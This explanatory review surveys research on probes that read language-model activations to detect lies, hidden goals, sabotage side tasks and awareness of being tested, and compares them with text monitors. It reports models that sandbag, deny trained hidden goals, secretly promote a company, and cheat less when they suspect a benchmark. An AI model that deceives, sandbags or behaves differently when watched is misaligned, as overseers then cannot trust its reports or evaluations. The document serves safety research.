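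The competing monitors were language models that read the transcript up to the same step and rated how suspicious it was from 0 to 100. They could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt.

| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best action-only monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, and on one of the three largest agents the probes did not beat the monitors on SHADE-Arena by this measure. The probes' advantage was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught more side-task steps than the monitors on all three agents. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe's catch rate was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a large open model used as a monitor, and the probe needed far less computation.

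The comparison favoured the probes in some ways. Claude Opus 5.5 and two other commercial models did worse than the best open monitors because their providers blocked some requests, so a text monitor without these blocks might have scored higher. As with Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, the activations can also reflect the instruction itself, which the text monitors did not receive. A probe that detected only the instruction would wrongly flag the steps before the side task began, but it would still separate many sabotage steps from the honest runs.

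Two other choices make the absolute figures optimistic. The researchers set each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless steps they used in the test. On BashArena, where long runs produced false alarms, they asked a more specific question: whether the agent had taken actions towards "a hidden side task". Someone monitoring a real agent would not know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

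In both families with several sizes, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, every probe did far worse on the smallest agent than on the larger ones, and most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest. The wording of the question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. These results agree with the trend Cooney and colleagues found for prompted lies. One possible reason is that larger models represent their past actions more accurately.

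More training data also helped. The researchers trained probes for the three largest models on anywhere from about 3,000 examples to the full training set of about 153,000, keeping the mixture of sources the same. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the full training set size.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Text monitors have some advantages over probes. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that a monitor can use its own knowledge to estimate what the suspected model knows, and can follow the context of a whole conversation in a way that probes cannot. But these advantages disappear if the only evidence of a lie is inside the model, as when two models deny having the same secret goal in identical words but only one of them has it.

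Hollinsworth and colleagues call such cases introspective falsehoods. They tested their probes on three kinds, although they had trained them mainly on contextual falsehoods. For the first kind, they took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pointing to a different answer. They compared responses where the model followed the hint with responses where it didn't. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe was nearly perfect for Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, but so was a simpler method called self-report, which uses no probe and measures how much more probability the model gives to admitting the lie than to denying it.

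The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The groups also differ in wording, so a probe might partly detect the style of official statements.

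The third test is the most directly comparable to *Did you lie?*, because seven of its eight model organisms are the same. Each model denied either the hidden goal it had been trained to pursue or a goal it did not have. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who made the eighth model themselves, removed the reasoning and trained a separate probe for each model. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths sandbagger.

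The researchers suspect that the maths sandbagger does not always believe it has a hidden goal. When they included an example of its sandbagging earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but it also changes the task, since the denial now contradicts something in the transcript. Such a denial should be easier to detect with a probe trained on contextual falsehoods.

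Their own model organism shows how beliefs can depend on the character a model plays. If the system prompt says the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. If the prompt says the user has a free account, it behaves like the original model. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who talked only to that persona would have learned nothing about the business persona.

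### Why the results differ

On the trained liars, Cooney and colleagues' best probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, while the axial probe's median was 0.908. The axial probe used a larger dataset and more layers, but self-report, which uses no training data, had a median of 0.913 on the same eight models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how Hollinsworth and colleagues posed the question, compared the two possible replies and selected the denials. They kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not, which gives cleaner labels but may also leave out harder cases.

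The choice of threshold makes the gap look larger. Cooney and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance on unrelated chat, as anyone checking an unfamiliar model for lies would have to do. The 94% for Bird Labs uses a threshold set on the same model's honest denials, so comparing it with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would not isolate the difference between the probes.

Probe performance also depends on how the researchers produced the lies. The near-perfect results on SHADE-Arena and BashArena come from agents whose instructions included the side task. Their deception resembles the prompted lies on which all of Cooney and colleagues' detectors worked well. When models learned the secret through fine-tuning, the new probes ranged from excellent to poor. Cooney and colleagues add that their training method imitates responses to a system prompt, so even the fine-tuned models may differ from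 one that learned to lie by itself during ordinary training.

For most of the large agents, the type of probe made little difference. When trained on FIBS, the four types had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another, which suggests that the data mattered more than the added complexity of some probes. Kimi K3 was an exception, with the linear probes scoring 0.89 and the axial and EFC probes 0.98. More varied data does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied datasets, its median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, an earlier version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend training probes for specific kinds of deception, and report that this improves results. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead aim for a single detector trained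 on enough examples of every kind.

Finally, the two studies gave their text judges different information. In *Did you lie?*, the judge that beat the probes could read the model's reasoning, and the test contained only lies that the reasoning revealed. In *Telling FIBS*, the monitors that lost to the probes could read only the model's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose that comparison because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. Their main results don't include a judge that reads the reasoning, which would be harder for probes to beat when a model still reasons openly.

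## Why do truth and deception probes fail on new data?

A probe that separates lies from honest answers well on one dataset may do no better than guessing on another. A 2026 experiment showed this with three datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used to test their probe: role-playing scenarios, reports from a model that had traded on inside information, and sandbagging on a safety evaluation. The experimenter trained probes on each dataset for five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other two datasets, the average over all 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset was 0.468, where guessing would score 0.5.

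Only 11 of the 30 results were below 0.5, but some were far below it. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing had an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually scored honest answers above deceptive ones. Without these five results, the average would still be only about 0.52. Reversing the scores would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

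A real monitor may perform better than these figures suggest. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, so the small models were processing another model's lies rather than generating their own. Model size may also matter, since truth probes on LLaMA-2 models generalised better as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The choice of layer may matter as well. The experiment used activations from about a quarter of the way through each model, where the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.157 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the same role-playing data about halfway through the same model, and it scored 0.606.

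Even so, the problem appears in more than one experiment. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) reports that, among probes for eight behaviours, deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain changed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147.

### How a shortcut can reverse a probe

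The earlier difference-of-means example had honest activations at (1, 0) and (2, 1) and deceptive ones at (1, 3) and (2, 4). Suppose the first entry measures the length of the reply and the second measures deception. If the deceptive replies in the training data happen to be longer, their activations move to (3, 3) and (4, 4).

The averages are now (1.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5), so the direction is (2, 3). The midpoint is (2.5, 2), which gives a boundary score of 2 × 2.5 + 3 × 2 = 11. A long, honest reply at (6, 0.5) scores 12 + 1.5 = 13.5, so the probe flags it. A short lie at (0, 3) scores 9, so the probe misses it. Logistic regression without a penalty also flags the long, honest reply, which scores 7 on its direction of (1, 2), above the boundary of 6.5.

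A shortcut like this can also push the AUROC far below 0.5. In a new dataset, the honest replies might be long, at (6, 0.5) and (7, 1), and the lies short, at (0, 3) and (1, 3.5). The first probe gives the honest replies 13.5 and 17 and the lies 9 and 12.5, so the AUROC is 0 because every honest reply scores higher than every lie. The second entry alone still separates them perfectly, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't show that the model has stopped representing deception.

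The role-playing and sandbagging datasets differ in this way, since the first contains free-form dialogue and the second multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.99 or more even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that something easier to detect than deception separated the two groups. The experiment did not identify this shortcut, and Kumar attributes similar reversals to the geometry of the model's representations, so the shortcut explanation is plausible but not established.

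Researchers have partly ruled out the possibility that truth probes measure how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, but negation can reverse this. For negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them was −0.63. Truth probes still often worked on such statements.

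### The instruction or the lie?

A deception probe trained on contrasting instructions may, as noted earlier, detect the instruction instead of the lie, because its labels record only which instruction the model received. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often these labels match what the model did. If d₀ is the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, d₁ is the rate when told to deceive, and each instruction appears equally often, the label is right about lying in a share

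½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of cases. A model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one gives 80%. If it always follows both instructions, the share is 100%, and no amount of such data can show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction.

Jayabahu tested this type of probe on inserted responses that said nothing true or false about the matter in question. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, although there was no lie to detect. In another test, every trial had a deceptive instruction, and the probe had to separate cases where the model lied from cases where it didn't. Only two versions of this test had enough data to score, and the probe's AUROCs on them were 0.607 and 0.080.

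The paper's main experiment is a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1) and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random between trials, so a probe for the bit can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to output.

| User | Secret bit | Correct move in the game |
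|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a truth probe is trained on trials with allies, where the model is honest, the training data cannot determine whether it will track the bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are identical in the first two rows. With rivals they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to exactly 1.

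Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

Because the second probe succeeded, the activations must contain something more about the bit than the prescribed answer and the user's role. Let a be the prescribed answer and r the role, with r = 1 for a rival. The bit is 1 when exactly one of a and r is 1, and no weighted sum of a and r can identify those cases with a threshold t. The sum would have to exceed t when only one of them is 1, so each weight would have to exceed t. It would also have to stay below t when both are 0, so t would have to be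 positive. The weights would then add up to more than 2t, and so to more than t, but the sum has to stay below t when both are 1.

The probe could be detecting a copy of the number in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore made a version where the model has to work out the bit from two queue lengths and a rule for comparing them. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. Copying would not explain this delay, since a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the most striking result still comes from the simpler game with one-letter answers.

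### True for whom?

When a model plays a character, a truth probe might measure either what the model represents as true or what the character would say is true. In Ghosh's test with the scholar from 1500, the probe's scores moved towards "true" on false claims that were accepted at the time. A detector that flags statements the probe scores as false would therefore tend to miss these claims, whether or not they count as lies.

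Removing the truth directions hardly weakened the persona's effect on the answers, but the directions may have come from the wrong position in the text. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1 to 18% of the persona's effect. It predicted the answers well, but what it measured played little part in producing them. The probe could still serve as a monitor for as long as the correlation lasted.

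A shift towards "true" could also mean that role-play makes all kinds of false statements look truer. *When role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing falsehoods that people of the character's era believed with falsehoods on the same topic that they would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them has to come from what the character would endorse.

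Truth directions may be related to characters even without explicit role-play. One hypothesis is that some groups of writers in the pretraining data are more truthful than others, that each group's texts share recognisable features, and that a model learns to represent which kind of writer it is imitating. Consistent with this, researchers have found that a probe can predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it. If the hypothesis is right, a truth probe partly measures the type of speaker, and it could misclassify a false statement from a character who sounds reliable.

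Different kinds of falsehood may also have different directions. One set of experiments in 2026 found that truth directions from different domains overlap only partly, and that training a base model into a chat model moves the sycophancy direction further from the others. Probes trained on factual truth then failed to detect sycophancy, and vice versa. Each probe might still measure its own kind of falsehood correctly, so this problem is different from a probe learning a shortcut.

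### Better than a random direction?

A model might recognise deception when asked about it without representing its own deception as it writes. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidently Deceptive*. They showed Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B their own earlier responses, along with a definition of deception, and asked whether each response was deceptive. They trained probes on the activations just before the model gave its verdict, using labels from another model that had read the reasoning and the answer. These probes worked well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96.

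The researchers then took activations from when the models originally wrote the responses. They averaged each response's activations and compared pairs of responses to the same question, one deceptive and one not. The probes trained on answers without the reasoning scored the deceptive response higher in 66 to 69% of pairs. This may not reflect a real signal, because about a quarter to a half of random directions separated the pairs at least as well, counting reversed directions. The top 5% of random directions reached 73% in Qwen and 82% in GPT-OSS.

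Random directions do so well here because a few components dominate the averaged activations, and the largest of them tracks response length. Almost any direction overlaps a little with that component, so if deceptive responses tend to be longer or shorter, almost any direction will partly separate them. In GPT-OSS, the scores also differed about as much between two responses with the same label when only one had a deceptive instruction. The result doesn't establish that the models represent their deception while writing, and Asad and colleagues don't claim that it does. It doesn't rule this out either, because these larger differences could hide a weak signal. Asad and colleagues suggest a test that first rescales the activations so that no component dominates.

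Unsupervised truth probes have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to receive opposite scores. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that random probes are more than 50% accurate on its tests, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Many perpendicular directions also satisfy the requirement and give accurate answers, so a researcher who finds only one could mistake it for the model's representation of truth.

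### Can any probe capture truth?

A more general objection comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. His undefinability theorem states that no consistent formal system that is expressive enough can contain a truth predicate for all of its own sentences. As Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, explains, such a predicate T would have to satisfy

T("φ") ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. The system could then form a sentence that says of itself that it is not true. If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true.

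In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) applies this reasoning to probes. An example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe classifies the sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. English can describe any probe and its output, so no probe can be right about every English sentence.

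Jansma tried paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 held-out sentences and correctly scored the self-referential sentence "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences had no clear pattern.

Letting truth come in degrees from 0 to 1 resolves some self-referential paradoxes, but not all. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, and x = ½ satisfies both. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or above, the sentence is false and should score 0.

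The argument is sound, but it has little to do with directions, despite the essay's title. It applies equally to a nonlinear classifier and to a person who must answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?", so it gives no reason to prefer another kind of detector to a linear probe. It also doesn't explain the failures on new data, because the statements in those datasets are about things like whether a model traded on inside information, and none mention the probe's score. Even the held-out sentences that Jansma's own probe misclassified were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

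The argument is weaker still against a lie detector, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a model asserts, "The lie detector will flag this sentence." If the model believes this, it is being honest, and the detector is right not to flag the sentence, even though that makes the sentence false. If the model believes the detector won't flag it, the model is lying. The detector is then right to flag the sentence, although doing so makes it true. The paradox returns only if the model can predict the detector's output perfectly. Jansma also thinks that truth probes are useful for catching misaligned behaviour, and compares this to mathematics, which has made progress despite the undefinability of truth.

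### When is a reading a belief?

Lie detection needs a way to measure what a model believes. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann were pessimistic about the methods of the time, partly for conceptual reasons and partly because supervised probes and CCS failed in their tests on LLaMA 30B. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate on matters the model ought to know about. It should be coherent, so that, for example, a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects. And the model should use it to decide what to say or do.

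Today's truth probes usually meet the first condition, at least on simple facts. Their coherence depends on the training data. Jayabahu describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a second component that depends on whether the statement is negated. A probe trained this way could be accurate on "Paris is in France" but wrong on "Paris is not in France". Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two components.

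The cross-dataset failures call the uniformity condition into question. A model may have one belief system that the training data were too narrow to find, but the directions for different kinds of falsehood overlap only partly, which suggests that narrow data are not the whole explanation. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs* raised the possibility that, in a system that can wear "many masks", a feature might play the role of a belief only under a certain style of prompt. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that trait directions change with the persona, which makes this more plausible, although traits are not beliefs.

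The evidence on whether models use the directions that probes find is mostly discouraging. Jayabahu added to Ghosh's results by steering the Gemma model that always lied to rivals along the direction of the perfect truth probe. Even pushes larger than a typical activation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, steering with the more accurate probe again had less effect on the answers than steering with a less accurate one, trained on allies alone. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the less accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, against 37% and 52% for the more accurate probe's. The push was the same on every trial, so the larger effect may have come from favouring the answer "1" rather than from changing anything like a belief.

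Asking a model what it believes is simpler and requires no access to its activations. Asad and colleagues had models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct. They used two tests in which nobody told the models to lie. Low ratings separated deceptive responses from other responses with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

It failed on some models that had been fine-tuned to answer questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87 out of 1, and in one of them the ratings separated false answers from true ones no better than chance. The researchers write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. If the models do believe them, a lie detector is correct not to flag them, the same difficulty Cooney and colleagues found with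 model organisms. If they don't, asking the model and reading its activations could both give the wrong answer, and only the use condition might reveal the error.

### Mixing the training contexts

The most direct remedy for a shortcut is to include training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the two-entry example, these would be long honest replies and short lies. In Jayabahu's game, they are the rival trials. Other work has found that separate kinds of falsehood give different directions, but that training on several kinds together still gives one direction that works across them. Hollinsworth and colleagues take the same approach with a large, varied dataset that also controls for length.

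Jayabahu's perfect scores do not show exactly how much mixing helps, because the mixed probes had about 700 training examples, the ally-only probes had about 350, and no experiment gave both the same number. Mixing also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have before the model is caught. It removes only the shortcuts that someone has thought of or that happen to fail on the varied data.

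Retraining a probe for each new situation can itself make the probe fail. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, playing a simpler version of the game, 15 system prompts that worded the instructions for treating rivals differently. Truth probes retrained on the ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some prompts had made the truth harder to read from the model's activations. A single probe, trained under one prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Both read the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

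An unchanged probe sometimes does worse than a retrained one. When Jayabahu took a direction from the game with a stated bit and tested it on the version with the queues, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores. Training the model further can also make a probe unreliable.

### Selecting a subspace

Yoo and Skapars looked for a fix that needs no examples of the new kind of deception. They assumed that deception looks alike across datasets in some parts of an activation, while other parts reflect the style of one dataset. In the two-entry example, keeping the second entry and discarding the first would fix the probe. Real activations don't come with labels showing which entries to keep, so they worked with the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations.

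They first checked that these 100 components contained enough information by training probes on them with labelled examples from the new datasets. These probes did well, with an AUROC of 0.936 on reports of insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. The role-playing probe therefore did poorly because of the direction it had learned, not because the components lacked information.

Next, they searched for the best subset of components, starting with none and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the probe's results on the new dataset. They trained the probe only on the role-playing data and used labels from the new dataset only to choose components. About 15 components were enough for each new dataset. This shows how well a probe trained on role-playing could do if someone knew which parts of the activation to use.

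To choose components without those labels, the researchers showed a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described each contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

| AUROC of probes on new data | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
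|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The components chosen by the language model closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. The 19 components with the most variance worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from using fewer components. Other simple selection rules also failed. The components that the role-playing probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation. Those that mattered most to a probe trained on sandbagging gave worse-than-chance results when their weights came from role-playing. A component can evidently separate lies from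 honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, so it helps a probe transfer only if the direction is the same in both.

The method depends on how well a language model can guess from 16 examples which contrasts will carry over to new data. It performed worst on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data. Yoo and Skapars tested it on one layer of one model, with one training dataset. They also did not remove the chosen components while the model was running, so the descriptions may not match what the components do in the model.

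## Can activations show that a model thinks it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It undermines safety testing if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because good results are then weak evidence of how it will treat real users. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a possible case. In a task that tempts AI agents to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This evidence comes from one line in one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

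Anthropic did not publish full results for scenarios that tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone, because the model often said it was in a test. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the company says it expects the model also recognised the tests when it did not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

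Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to the model that it is. They therefore looked for the answer in its activations.

### Probes trained on tests and ordinary requests

Nguyen and colleagues built difference-of-means probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from pairs of identical questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. They balanced the answers between options A and B so that the letter would not matter. They tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contrasts test questions with requests from real users.

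At the best of the 80 layers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored below 0.6. The researchers chose that layer using the same data they tested it on, so 0.816 is probably a little too high.

The probe also classified most prompts from existing deception tests as tests, including 100% of the insider trading prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and 81% of the role-playing prompts. In a fourth set, whose short prompts are closer to real situations, it classified 37% as tests. The model may therefore recognise many of these scenarios as artificial. But for insider trading and sandbagging, the probe tended to give higher test scores when the assistant was deceptive than when it was honest, so it seems to respond to more than artificiality.

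Steering gave little evidence that the model uses the direction. When the researchers told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was in deployment recovered 83%. But the model did badly because it was told to, so its answers may never have depended on whether it recognised a test.

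*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In six open models, the probe's scores hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the models random directions did at least as well. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little for any probe to predict.

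Steering towards the evaluator prompts made three of the four models tested mention tests more. This is weak evidence that the direction measures the model's own suspicion, because the same thing would happen if the direction simply put the idea of an evaluator into the text. In the Olmo 3 models, whose training checkpoints are public, the base model already separated tests from user requests. Base models have not yet learned to play an assistant that someone might test, so they may just be separating two kinds of text.

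### Recognition or style?

Test questions look different from ordinary requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset and got an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choice" and "would" with tests, and words such as "write" and "message" with users. The comparison with probes is not entirely fair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples from this dataset and the probes did not. Still, the result shows that a direction for multiple-choice format could score well without representing anything about tests.

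Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate evaluation awareness from sensitivity to prompt format. She trained a standard probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on benchmark questions and real user requests of similar length. She then tested it on user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on opening lines from a benchmark of conversations. For comparison, she trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.

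| Prompts classed as tests | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a conversational benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently follows the format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

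But the labels in this experiment record where a prompt came from, while a probe for evaluation awareness should measure whether the model represents the prompt as a test. A user's question rewritten with four lettered options looks like a test, so a model could reasonably represent it as one, and the standard probe might be detecting this correctly. The second probe probably scored 100% by recognising the dataset, which was also in its training data, since a single line of everyday conversation gives hardly any hint of a test.

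A cleaner approach is to keep the task the same and change only what the prompt says about its purpose. Noël wrote six statements that the task was a test and six that it was ordinary use, then paired each of the first with each of the second to get 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts had a cosine similarity of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, so averaging over many wordings might capture something general.

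Whether larger models looked more aware depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the score rose with size for 21 of the contrasts and fell for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs at least nine wordings, but researchers have typically used one.

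At least one published score also fails the shuffled-label check. An earlier paper by Manek reported a best-layer score equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69 for the largest of these models. When Noël shuffled the labels used to build the direction, the best layer typically reached 0.70 to 0.72, so the published score is no better than chance. A single probe score is therefore poor evidence that models recognise tests, although these results don't rule out that they do.

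### Suppressing awareness before release

Developers have used such directions in the audits they describe in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An early example is the audit in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model became more aware of tests during post-training, and that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became more active. The researchers steered the model along these features, and along directions derived from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

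This suggests that the unsteered results were too favourable, provided that steering equally strongly in random directions does not have the same effect. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses a model that was trained to write type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made the model act during a test as if it were in ordinary use. Type hints are harmless and easy to count, so they show the change more clearly than a judge's rating of misalignment would.

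Later system cards also report how often evaluation awareness appears. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

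cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The omission matters because the effect could go either way. A model might be more careful because it expects a grader, or more reckless because it expects no real consequences, and both would count towards the 43%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

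### Turning activations into sentences

A probe measures only the concept in its training data, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and predicts the original activation, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average of

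‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to predict activations from text, and the verbaliser learns, through reinforcement learning, to write descriptions that make those predictions accurate. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents the activation as a paragraph instead of a list of features. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the NLA would explain 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80%.

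This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so training could produce a private code between the two parts. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

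### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such descriptions in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. Like max pooling, this rule can turn rare mistakes into frequent false alarms, but it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

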